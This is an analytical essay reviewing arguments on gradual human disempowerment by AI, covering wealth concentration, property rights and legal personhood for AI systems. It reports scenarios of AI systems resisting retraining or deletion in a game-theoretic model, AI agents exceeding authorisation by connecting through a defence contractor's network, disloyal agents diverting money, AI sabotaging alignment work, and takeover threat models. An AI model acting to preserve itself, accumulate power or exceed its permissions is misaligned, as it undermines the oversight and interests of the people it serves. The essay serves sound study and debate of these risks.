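Duvenaud told Wiblin that he puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. He means a world in which almost everything he values is gone, though people might not literally be dead. They might, for example, survive only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. He also counts being replaced by more competitive beings as doom, even if those beings are fairly interesting.

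This estimate covers both gradual and sudden loss of control. Wiblin asked him to divide the risk between the two, but Duvenaud gave only a total. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people gradually lose some of their influence and then lose the rest through an alignment failure or a faster takeover.

The figure also depends heavily on what Duvenaud values. He said his estimate would fall to perhaps 5–10% if he considered a future of flourishing competitors to be good. Someone who agreed with all his predictions but was content for other beings to inherit the world could therefore report a probability about a tenth as high.

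Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in economics and the social sciences and hopes that specialists will improve on his analysis. He is least sure about how people would lose their last source of income. He accepts that they might collect a small rent from the machine economy forever, but thinks it would be dangerous to depend on an economy they did not understand or run.

### Resistance

In August 2026, Jedlička objected that gradual accounts leave out resistance, and his objection applies directly to this account. He does not deny that competition, which Kulveit and colleagues describe, is a cause of disempowerment. But they mention revolt only briefly and assume that automated security forces could contain it.

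Jedlička's historical examples show that people fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. But he concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived, and both industries went on to mechanise. These cases are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. He thinks today's workers might do better because many of those at risk are skilled professionals who can organise. Hollywood's writers, for instance, went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI.

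The order in which AI replaces different workers could be decisive. If it replaces office workers ten years before it can replace police officers and soldiers, the unemployed will still face people who might refuse to act against them. If it replaces the security forces first, protest will be much weaker by the time most people have a reason to join it. Neither Jedlička nor Kulveit and colleagues establish which order is more likely.

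Jedlička also suggests that resistance could come before the technology. People who believe that machines will displace everyone may organise to prevent it, so on this view warnings about gradual disempowerment could help to stop it from happening. This is the opposite of a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. He calls an upheaval caused by such resistance a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI transforms the world.

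But people might organise on both sides. Jedlička expects some to become "AI loyalists" because their jobs depend on AI companies or because they are attached to AI companions, and they might defend the machines against everyone else. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

He is more convincing when he doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world. Europe has stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies, so the same technology may have quite different effects in each. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that countries that hold back may lose economic and military power to those that don't. Their argument is less persuasive if the countries that hold back include several of the largest economies.

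*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), which came out several months before Jedlička's critique, offers one explanation of why resistance might fail. "Policy myopia" is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, larger problems. Sahoo argues that AI systems designed to capture attention would make this worse. A flood agency, for example, would keep moving its engineers from maintaining dams to whatever emergency was in the news. As the experts left, the agency would rely more on AI recommendations, until nobody there knew enough to challenge them. The AI systems would continue to pursue whatever goals people had given them years earlier, even if people's values had changed.

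Sahoo turns this into a formula for human decision-making capacity, C, meaning an institution's ability to question and change what the AI recommends:

next year's C = this year's C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if people do not use their capacity)

D is the share of decisions that the institution leaves to AI. If it leaves all of them and its staff never practise, capacity falls by 17% a year. Half of the capacity is gone in less than four years, and about 6% remains after fifteen. Sahoo concludes that institutions would pass a point of no return after 15–20 years. Slower or faster decay widens the range to 8–50 years.

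Sahoo finds it significant that the decline ends in the same place at every rate tested. But the formula makes this almost inevitable, because nothing in it can raise capacity. An institution that delegates half its decisions and keeps its staff practised still loses 4% of its capacity a year and never recovers. If it could restore 5% a year by hiring and training, its capacity would grow. The model therefore assumes that institutions cannot rebuild lost capacity, which Jedlička disputes.

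Sahoo also looks for the pattern in the American federal budget. By his classification, inflation-adjusted spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and did not recover when the financial crisis ended. He describes this as a fall from about 86% of federal spending to about 52%, but those percentages imply a total budget of around $175 billion, and the federal government spends trillions. Even if the dollar figures are right, they show at most that emergencies can crowd out prevention when humans make the decisions.

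## The view that people would stay in control as owners of the machines

Some writers expect people in general to end up like landlords, with machines in place of tenants. Tenants pay a landlord because she owns the building and the courts will evict them if they stop, whether or not she is useful to them. On this view, people could lose every job and still keep their income, along with the influence that money brings.

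### Davidson's case

The researcher Tom Davidson defends this view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He agrees with them that people will stop earning wages, but asks who will get the income instead. If machines cannot own anything, all of it goes to their owners. If machines do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of the machines' computing power, because it is easy to copy any AI system that earns more. The machines would then have nothing left to save. If their wages stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

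The claim that machines would earn low wages applies Malthus's argument to them, since they would multiply until they earned only enough to subsist. One commenter objected that by the same logic monkeys would have nothing to fear from people, who can also multiply until they live at subsistence. Davidson replied that the human economy makes nothing for monkeys, whereas machines would be working for human customers. That is a fair answer about what the economy would produce, but it doesn't address competition for scarce resources. A trillion machines that spent their whole wage on electricity would have no savings, but they would still bid up its price, as the bidders did in the land auction.

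Davidson expects people to keep their influence over culture too, because they would be the paying customers even if AI produced nearly everything they read and watched. He also expects that people exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit replied that culture also determines what customers want. His example was anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money, that influence what Elon Musk believes even though he is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that make culture. But another commenter pointed out that people own today's clickbait sites and still run them for profit.

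Davidson's argument about governments depends on how few people would have to agree, since he counts only dozens in charge of the leading states and AI companies. If AI is aligned, they can get honest advice from it about where their rivalry is heading, and they have a selfish reason to stop before they lose control themselves. They would also deal with one another for years, so each could punish a rival who broke an agreement. Davidson thinks it also helps that the process is slow. A coup may succeed before anyone can respond, but people could see a gradual loss of influence happening and use better AI than today's to reverse it.

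The slowness helps less if the early signs are weak. In the worked example at the start, people still hold 89% of all wealth after fifty years, with most of the loss still to come. They may also have less power to respond by the time they are sure there is a problem.

Davidson concludes that without misalignment, a few people would likely hold nearly all the power. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. For most people, power held by a few would be only slightly better than everyone losing it.

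He also tries to make the best case against his own view, and finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, spread across several rival blocs, selling systems that don't seek power but pursue worthless projects of their own when they can get away with it. Anyone who wants to stay competitive has to use these systems, even though the systems pass on less than 1% of what they produce. In this scenario, people adopt ideologies that excuse the arrangement, and companies stop selling AI that tells customers unwelcome truths.

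Governments in this scenario struggle to make a deal because they cannot check each other's AI. Checking would require one country's AI to inspect the other's code and training data, and the other country refuses because the inspector might pass on its secrets. Davidson finds the story coherent but unlikely. He argues that radical cultural change has often had to wait for an older generation to die, and that medicine in this future would keep older people alive. A commenter replied that old people usually lose their influence long before they die.

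A co-author of Kulveit's paper raised the more serious difficulty that honest advice might not be enough. A leader might knowingly accept a bargain that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets his AI do as it likes with his domain. Leaders who refused such bargains could fall behind those who accepted them. Davidson asked why a leader wouldn't hand over to an AI that represented his interests. The co-author answered that safe AI may perform so much worse that competition rules it out. If so, AI would be misaligned in practice even though people knew how to align it.

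### Prosperity without wages

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect a much wider group to benefit. Barnett is the same economist who put the chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2125 at two in three. The three accept that wages will collapse but argue that most people will still be vastly better off, because they will live on investments, rent and public benefits. All three have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Their company, Mechanize, is working towards full automation, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

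Barnett and colleagues cite the decline of child labour as a precedent. Farming families once needed their children to help from about the age of five, but machines made those families rich enough to send the children to school instead, and governments later banned most child labour. Rich countries have also raised public social spending from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to 15–35% today. Barnett and colleagues expect the same trend to free adults from work.

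They compare the result to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. Most benefits there go only to citizens, who can retire at 50 with a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. In the future they describe, everyone lives like the citizens, and trillions of machines do the migrants' work. If American output and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

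With roughly 270 million adults, this would cost about $40 trillion a year. That is more than the United States produces now, but a tenfold economy could afford it, since it would be only about an eighth of output. The assumption that tax revenue would grow in line with output is weaker, because most federal revenue now comes from taxing wages, which would collapse according to the essay. Congress would have to raise most of the money elsewhere, presumably from the owners of the machines.

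Barnett and colleagues doubt that rich people could prevent this. They argue that if the rich controlled politics, progressive taxes and large welfare programmes would not exist. But those programmes grew while governments needed workers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Barnett and colleagues also concede that people with no capital might "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". They consider this risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies, but those citizens are a minority of the world's population. Someone in a poor country that owns few machines might have no more claim to the income from machines elsewhere than a migrant labourer in Qatar has to a Qatari pension.

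### How owners would pull apart

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), argue that even among owners, small differences would grow without limit. They start from Piketty's claim that inequality tends to rise because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because the need for workers limited inequality. When the rich built more factories, they had to compete for workers to run them, so wages rose and the return on each factory fell.

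They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the wells. Suppose ten wells earn $10 a day each, or $100 in total. If the owners dig ten more, water becomes so plentiful that each well might earn only $4, and their total income falls to $80. The people who drink the water benefit. But robots can work in new factories without people, so under full automation another factory would not raise anyone's wages, and the return on factories need not fall much.

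Without the brake, differences in saving and returns compound into large gaps in wealth. Suppose two sisters inherit equal fortunes and both earn 10% a year. One reinvests 90% of her income and the other 60%, so their wealth grows at 9% and 6%. The thrifty sister is ten times richer after about 83 years. If she also earns 12%, because richer investors can get better deals, it takes about 52 years. Trammell and Patel expect returns under full automation to be far higher than today's, which would widen the gap faster. If both sisters earned 50%, the same saving habits would produce a tenfold gap in about 21 years.

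Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation might raise the coefficient to about 0.95, even if everyone afterwards faced the same taxes, saved at the same rate, earned the same returns and suffered no sudden losses. If the richest also saved more or earned more, it would keep rising towards 1.

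Unequal returns are already common. Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Small investors mostly cannot buy into these companies during their fastest growth. When their essay appeared, an ordinary American retirement account could not invest directly in the AI developer xAI, but the sultan of Oman could. In January 2026, Innes McFee, chief executive of Oxford Economics, said that AI had raised American household wealth by more than 7%. Pringle (2026) reports that the gains are expected to reinforce a "K-shaped" economy, in which the well-off pull ahead while others fall behind.

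The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, while the poorer half own 1%. These figures count against the claim in *Life after work* that owning a little capital will probably be enough. If the poorer half now receives 15% of national income, and all income one day went to shareholders, the economy would have to grow 15-fold for that half's dividends to match its current income. The many households with no shares would still get nothing. About half of poorer Americans' wealth is in their homes, and Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house in Kansas City would be of much use in a robot economy.

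Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. They have grown quickly by importing machinery and know-how that made their plentiful workers more productive. If workers added little, each country's income would depend mostly on the capital it started with. Income from natural resources would help some countries, but it makes up only about 5% of world income.

AI could instead keep inequality at its current level. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that everyone would have roughly equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel accept that the same budget would eventually buy the same advice. But richer people can buy more advice. Even with equal returns, fortunes would still diverge, though more slowly, because advisers can't make clients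 save money they would rather spend.

Owners of capital would not necessarily receive all income, even under near-complete automation. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) studies an economy in which the share of automated tasks approaches 100%, and derives a condition for "capital dominance", in which all national income goes to owners. As Bond and Kremens explain in a 2024 presentation, their model takes the advance of automation as given and treats saving, wages and returns in the standard way. It therefore cannot show whether owners would keep what they legally own.

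### Whether owners could keep up with new wealth

Trammell and Patel assume without argument that property rights survive. In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says they must also assume that people stay alive, remain the main holders of capital, and invest sensibly even though machines can outthink them. He agrees that if all this holds, the rest is "basic math", but he considers such a world absurd.

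In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge doubts that people would remain the main owners of capital even if the law protected them perfectly. He compares them to the landed aristocrats, who controlled most capital and much of politics on the eve of the Industrial Revolution. Industry needed enormous investment, so they seemed ideally placed to dominate the new economy. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players, often without any violence, because the new wealth came from factories and railways instead of farmland.

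People who spread their money across many companies through an index fund could still miss most of the growth. The fund buys shares in every company on a list of established companies, and Millidge expects most of the growth to come from new ones. Some new companies also barely need outside money. Many industrialists, for example, bought one mill with a small loan and used its profits to buy the next, so outsiders had little chance to invest.

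Owners also find it hard to charge newcomers the full value of what they lend. Suppose a landowner knows that a field earns a farmer $100 a year above his costs, so she charges nearly $100 in rent. A manufacturer wants the same field for a factory that would earn $1,000. The landowner knows little about factories and is pleased to get $300, which leaves the manufacturer with $700 to invest in another factory. Millidge expects AI systems to accumulate capital from people in the same way, because the systems will understand their own abilities far better than the owners do.

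Davidson replies that people would not have to rely on index funds, because they could ask AI to find good investments, much as they now pay venture capitalists to do. A commenter writing on Kulveit's behalf objected that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the advice they got. But another commenter noted that the same rules would exclude most AI systems at least as strictly. Such restrictions favour well-connected people over everyone else, as Trammell and Patel predict, but do not obviously favour machines over people.

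The parallel with the aristocracy has a similar weakness, because the manufacturer who keeps the $700 is a person and can own money. If he were an AI system with an owner, the owner would get the $700. Millidge's argument therefore works only if AI agents can keep what they earn, in law or in practice. He thinks there is little direct profit in building agents that work for themselves, but he expects some to appear because of mistakes or hostile users, or because companies gradually give their systems more autonomy.

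He is also more hopeful about living standards than his title suggests. He thinks people may enjoy great abundance as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero, and that their political power may outlast their economic power. He notes that many descendants of aristocrats probably live better than their ancestors did.

### Who would enforce the owners' claims

Shares and title deeds are worth something only if a state enforces them. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit accepts that people could in principle own index funds or live on taxes from AI, but says that both would make them more dependent on the state. Davidson wondered what would change, since property already depends completely on the state. A commenter who answered for Kulveit said that someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Full automation would leave nearly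 everyone, like the pensioner, unable to fall back on wages.

Kulveit also warns that income can belong to people in name only. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors collected duties that medieval kings could set and spend. The present king has almost no say in how taxes are set or spent. A commenter objected that kings did not lose these powers through gradual, peaceful change. Parliament's supporters fought and beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully after seeing what happened to those who refused. On this reading, the comparison suggests a few violent takeovers followed by surrender elsewhere.

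Mowshowitz thinks that powerful AI systems would have little reason to respect human property. He notes that groups with great wealth but little power have often had their wealth confiscated, and suggests that AI systems could agree to take people's property while respecting one another's. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

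Mowshowitz thinks supporting everyone would be easy if people did stay in control. In an economy a thousand times larger than today's, a 0.1% tax would raise as much as the whole economy now produces. He would not mind other people owning galaxies while he had plenty to live on, except that great wealth tends to turn into political power.

Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because they could still do damage. They write that power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production, and that technology may spread the ability to destroy more widely. In a comment under their essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubts this for two reasons. Engineered viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. And if the threat did work, the state would have every reason to reduce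 the danger posed by a large population free to move around.

### Whom the machines would serve

In his reply, Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI would be loyal to. If it serves the state as an institution, he expects officials to end up approving decisions they no longer control. If it serves the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which he expects citizens and other parts of the state to resist. Davidson asks why officials would not foresee losing control and change the AI's instructions. He also asks why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official aims, which include protecting its people.

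Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. When Kulveit says aligned AI would not be enough, he means AI that does what its developers want and handles conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. If alignment meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he would agree that it solves the problem. Davidson holds that the weaker kind of alignment would be enough to make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

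Like Shulman, Davidson doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because companies could assign millions of AI systems to research the problem, working more than a hundred times faster than people. If these systems sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that deceives people and seeks power. Davidson allows for a middle case, in which alignment gets harder as AI becomes more capable, or customers prefer AI that flatters them. The plan also requires people to rely on systems whose loyalty is still in question. People do not always choose advisers well, and one commenter asked why political leaders so often appoint bad ones now.

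### How wealth could leak away

An owner can lose wealth to machines, or to other people, in several ways.

| Leak | Who gains | Does it need misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A disloyal AI agent diverts money | The AI's own projects, or the company that made it | Yes in the first case, no in the second |
| A poor AI agent invests badly | Investors with better agents | No |
| Middlemen charge fees | Whoever owns the middlemen | No |
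| New firms dilute old fortunes | Whoever owns the new firms | No |
| Someone seizes the property | A government, its allies, or AI systems | Only if AI systems seize it for themselves |

Small losses compound, so an owner who pays 1% of her assets in fees every year has, after a century, only about 37% of what she would have had without them. She loses just as much if the agent managing her money earns one percentage point a year less than its rivals. An agent that is aligned with the company that made it can still be disloyal to her, for example by steering her savings into that company's own funds.

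An owner may also be unable to tell whether money is missing. The essay *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* suggests that as AI makes false information easy to produce, people will find it harder to prove what they own or check that they are receiving everything they are owed. Humans alone could be responsible for the fraud.

Without misaligned AI, most of these leaks move wealth from some people to others. A bank's fees go to its shareholders and a new firm's profits go to its founders, so people as a whole still own everything. That supports Davidson's forecast of concentrated power. But if an AI system could own the bank or found the firm for itself, fees and dilution would move wealth from people to machines, even if every system obeyed the law and did its job well.

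## The dispute over legal rights for AI systems

In law, an AI system is property, like a spreadsheet, and any money it makes belongs to somebody else. Legal personhood would change that, because a legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. A legal person doesn't have to be human or conscious, and companies have been legal persons for centuries. Legal personhood doesn't bring every right that people have, so a company can own a factory but can't vote.

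The right to own property matters most to the claim that small advantages could add up, because it would let machines legally hold wealth and build on it. Legal personhood would also make the process harder to reverse, since courts would have to protect a machine's property against people who wanted it back.

### An owner that never dies

Some of the advantages that worry critics come from being a machine, not from having rights. A trading program that works all night may earn more than a trader who sleeps. Today the program's owner gets the extra money, but legal personhood would let the program keep it.

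A machine that never dies can keep its fortune undivided, which gives it more influence than any one heir to an equal human fortune. Suppose a woman and a machine each have $1 million, and both fortunes grow at 5% a year after all spending. After ninety years, each fortune is worth about $81 million. If the woman's fortune has been divided between two children in each of three generations, her eight great-grandchildren have about $10 million each. Together they are still as rich as the machine, so dividing estates doesn't reduce the human share of wealth. But to buy a newspaper that costs more than any one of them has, the great-grandchildren would have to agree to pool their money, while the machine could buy it alone.

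Companies and universities can also outlive any person, but people have a claim on their money. Shareholders want dividends, and a university has to spend money on students and research. Nobody would have such a claim on a machine that owned itself.

### Bayern's company with no owner

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law might already allow something close to AI personhood. In his method, a founder creates a limited liability company (LLC), a type of firm whose founders can write most of its internal rules. She signs an operating agreement that requires the company to act on a program's output, transfers money to it, and then resigns as its only member. The company can still own things and sign contracts, but software now controls it and it has no human owner.

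The program would not be a legal person, but it would control one, and the practical difference might be small.

The weakest step is the resignation. Under a model law that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, or that two such companies could own each other. Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, objected that legislators never meant to allow ownerless companies and that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes as allowing them. Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, thought the method might well work and found this alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that such companies would do best in crime, since a program cannot go to prison, and that states competing for incorporation business would be slow to stop them.

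Ordinary corporations offer less room for this. *How to Count AIs* points out that Delaware, for instance, requires directors to be natural persons. But Wyoming and Tennessee have passed laws for "decentralised autonomous organisations", which can make decisions through an algorithm. These laws mainly serve groups of people who vote through software, but they also allow code to do some of the work of a company's managers.

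### The case against rights

In *Human Indignity* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy builds on Bayern's method. He warns that an AI system in control of a company would gain the rights companies already have, and that further rights might follow. AI systems can also copy themselves, so if every copy could vote, human votes would soon count for almost nothing.

This is a strong argument against political rights, which depend on counting individuals, but a weaker one against property rights, because copying an AI system doesn't copy its bank balance. If a system with $1 million is copied a thousand times, the copies still have only $1 million between them, although they may be able to earn more with it.

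In an April 2025 opinion piece for The Hill, Josh Harlan warned that AI systems might accumulate rights quietly. This could happen without any parliament voting for AI personhood. A bank might let AI agents hold accounts because customers find it convenient, and a court might then protect those accounts because businesses have come to rely on them. Each decision could be sensible, and each would leave some firms wanting to keep it.

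The history of corporations partly supports this worry. American courts extended constitutional protections to companies case by case over more than a century, and the public never voted on the overall result. But legislatures can still tax, regulate and dissolve companies, so gradually granting rights does not necessarily put the holder beyond control.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, also opposes personhood for AI. If most voters agree, a politician would find it hard to propose AI personhood openly. Voters' opposition would do less to prevent the gradual process that Harlan describes, in which nobody asks for their view. Most people have also never encountered the machines in question, and their opinions may change once they depend on them or grow attached to them.

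### Salib and Goldstein's game

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most detailed case for rights, based on human safety rather than kindness to machines. It argues that people would be safer if AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for damage. The argument concerns systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan strategically and have somewhat different goals from their owners.

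The owner of such a system has a reason to replace it. If it shares 40% of the owner's goals, one that shares 80% is worth much more. The system can foresee this and has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein treat people and machines as two players in a game, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including switching a machine off or retraining it. The game's payoffs are illustrative.

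| | People attack | People leave machines alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines attack** | 1,000 each | Machines 5,000, people 0 |
| **Machines leave people alone** | Machines 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. If people hold back, the machines get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If people attack, the machines get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back.

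Threatening the machines with punishment does not help, because a system that already expects deletion has little to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple ban on deleting machines would be enough. With the payoffs above, a ban could work. People would exploit the machines and get 3,500, and the machines would obey and get 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides have only 3,999 to divide, and they need more than 4,000. Machines need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. People need more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the machines alone, and the machines would then attack.

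Contracts differ from such protections because they create value. Suppose a machine offers to design a vaccine in return for computing time. If both sides keep the bargain, each gains 3 units of value. Without courts, a side that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets nothing, so neither trusts the other and each ends up with 1. If a court can reduce the gain from cheating to 2, both sides do better by keeping their word.

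A treaty not to fight could not work in the same way, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But small trades can be repeated. After 1,667 trades worth 3 to each side, both have 5,001, slightly more than either could get from an attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that each side would then have a selfish reason to keep the peace. The machines also need property rights, or their owners could confiscate what they earned, and the right to sue, or people could force them into agreements by threatening to destroy them.

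They would not give machines every human right. They think rights to privacy, unrestricted copying and self-improvement would make people less safe, and they take no firm position on political rights.

### How much trade peace requires

The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that if later gains counted for less, peace would generally just take more trades, but it might instead become impossible. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.01, or 300. The total can exceed the required 5,000 only if the loss per trade is below 0.06%.

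This condition is easier to meet when the two sides trade more often. With one trade a day, peace could survive a discount rate of about 20% a year, but with one trade a month it would fail at any rate above about 0.7%. More generally, if both sides discount the future by 5% a year, the yearly gains from trade have to exceed 5% of what a side could get by attacking for peace to last.

Another assumption favours peace. In the model, a side that trades for years and then attacks gets 5,000 in total, as if its earlier profits had disappeared. A real attacker would probably keep them and might take the other side's as well. Counting those profits changes the result of the three-round game that Salib and Goldstein use for their formal demonstration, in which each peaceful trade is worth 4 and a one-sided attack is worth 10. Three trades bring 12, more than the 10 from attacking. But a side that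 traded twice, kept the 8 and then attacked would have 18. Each side would expect this and try to attack first, so the peace would collapse from the last round back to the first.

Salib and Goldstein say that their result requires an open-ended game, which has no last round. Peace in such a game depends on the prospect of future trade. Past trade may build trust, but it does not reduce the temptation to attack.

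Even when trade is worth more than attacking, a side that expects an attack should attack. If future trade is worth 5,001, a side should choose peace only if it is at least 99.9% sure the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant AI systems rights before they are dangerous. People would give up some profit by doing so, which would be evidence that they meant to cooperate.

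Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but in each case neither side could cheaply replace the other. Trade also did not prevent the First World War, which they mention as a possible case of a country attacking a rival before the rival grew too strong.

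### When one side keeps getting stronger

The compounding claim concerns a side whose power keeps growing, but the payoffs in the game stay the same. Salib and Goldstein's discussion of war offers a way to test the claim. In their example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side therefore expects 40% of the original resources from fighting and should accept any settlement that gives it more.

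The same calculation works when the machines become more likely to win.

| Machines' chance of winning | Resources the war destroys | Machines' expected share from war | What people could keep in a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 20% | 79% | 1–21% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1–2% |

A peaceful settlement is possible in every row, because war always destroys something. But people's share shrinks as the machines become stronger, and shrinks further if the machines can win without much damage. So the argument against war can be correct and people can still end up relatively disempowered. If people need 10% of the land to feed themselves, as in the land auction, a peaceful settlement could even leave them hungry.

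People who foresaw this might prefer to fight while their chances were still even. The machines could promise to be generous later, but nobody could hold them to it. Salib and Goldstein think that rights avoid this trap because trade makes both sides richer. They do so only if trade creates enough wealth and people get enough of it. A war today would give people 40% of current resources on average. For waiting to be worthwhile, the economy has to roughly double if people expect to keep 21% of it later, or grow fifty-fold if they expect to keep 0.8%.

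Trade could also lose its value as machines improve. Salib and Goldstein expect machines to keep hiring people through comparative advantage, but only if the machines are short of something that people do not use. A machine short of computer chips, which people do not consume, gains by paying someone to maintain its servers. But if it is short of energy, it does better to take the power stations and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein hope that very capable machines would remove such shortages, perhaps by building fusion reactors, but the machines could then run short of land, which people also need.

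Salib and Goldstein accept that rights will not help if machines become strong enough to defeat humans with almost no loss to themselves, writing that "we are dead either way." They recognise that owning property could help a moderately powerful system reach that point, so they would attach duties to its rights. A machine could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve itself without human oversight, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much power a violation could give the machine, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone.

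They still conclude that rights are much more likely to reduce the danger than increase it. This conclusion depends on their assumption that conflict with moderately powerful machines is almost certain without rights. If the chance of conflict without rights were instead 10%, and people would lose half of those conflicts, the risk of defeat would be 5%. If rights then cut the chance of conflict to 6% but made the machines strong enough to win every time, the risk would rise to 6%.

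Their answer to the worry that rights would be hard to withdraw fits a sudden crisis better than a slow decline. They expect that if granting rights went badly, machines would do something frightening and people would unite against them. A gradual loss of human wealth and influence might involve no such event, and the machines' property would look lawful throughout.

### Barnett's case for freedom

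Matthew Barnett, who forecast that human wages could fall below subsistence, argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that an AI system with no legal right to own anything or choose its work has to hide its goals, give them up or rebel. If it could earn money and spend it on those goals, it would have a lawful alternative. He also thinks people should consider AI systems' own interests.

Barnett's argument is most persuasive for a system with a limited goal, such as obtaining computing time for a private project. It is less persuasive for a system that seeks as much as it can get, since each gain would give that system more power to demand further concessions. Barnett also accepts the transfer of wealth that opponents of AI rights want to prevent. Someone who fears rebellion most may find that transfer acceptable, while someone who fears slow displacement may object that it lets machines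 gain peacefully what they might otherwise have taken by force.

Both sides also have to consider how people would know what an AI system wanted. Developers who could reliably read its goals might be able to correct them instead of bargaining with it. If they could not read its goals, they would struggle to tell whether granting the system freedom had satisfied it.

### Companies that machines run and people own

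*How to Count AIs*, by Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel, proposes a compromise. AI agents would run companies called algorithmic corporations, or A-corps, but identifiable people would own the companies. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, while the agents would have no legal identity.

The first problem the paper discusses is how to work out who is responsible when something goes wrong. In its opening example, an AI assistant offers to improve a user's slow internet connection, and the user accepts. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the user's home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. By then, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one decided to make that connection.

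An A-corp would have a digital certificate, like those browsers use to check a website's identity. Any action that carried the certificate would legally be the company's action. The human owner would first give the certificate to an AI manager, which could then give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A public registry would show who owned the company and what each agent could do. The authors think the law should eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for significant public dealings.

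If an A-corp caused harm, a court could take its money. This would leave the agents running it with less computing power for their own goals, giving them a reason to be careful about what they did and whom they trusted. A-corps whose agents chose badly would run out of money and close.

This would probably make agents easier to govern, but it would also create the kind of selection that Hendrycks fears. A-corps that protected and increased their resources would survive, whether or not they served people well. Fines would remove A-corps that harmed people in ways a court could recognise, but would do little about those that obeyed the law and outgrew their human competitors.

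Human ownership is, in theory, a stronger safeguard. The owner could take all the profits as dividends or close the company, which would keep the machines' legal share of wealth at zero. But the authors suggest that a sensible owner might pay successful agents a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the company's money on their own goals. If owners competed for the best agents, those salaries could grow, and wealth could pass to machines while humans still owned the shares.

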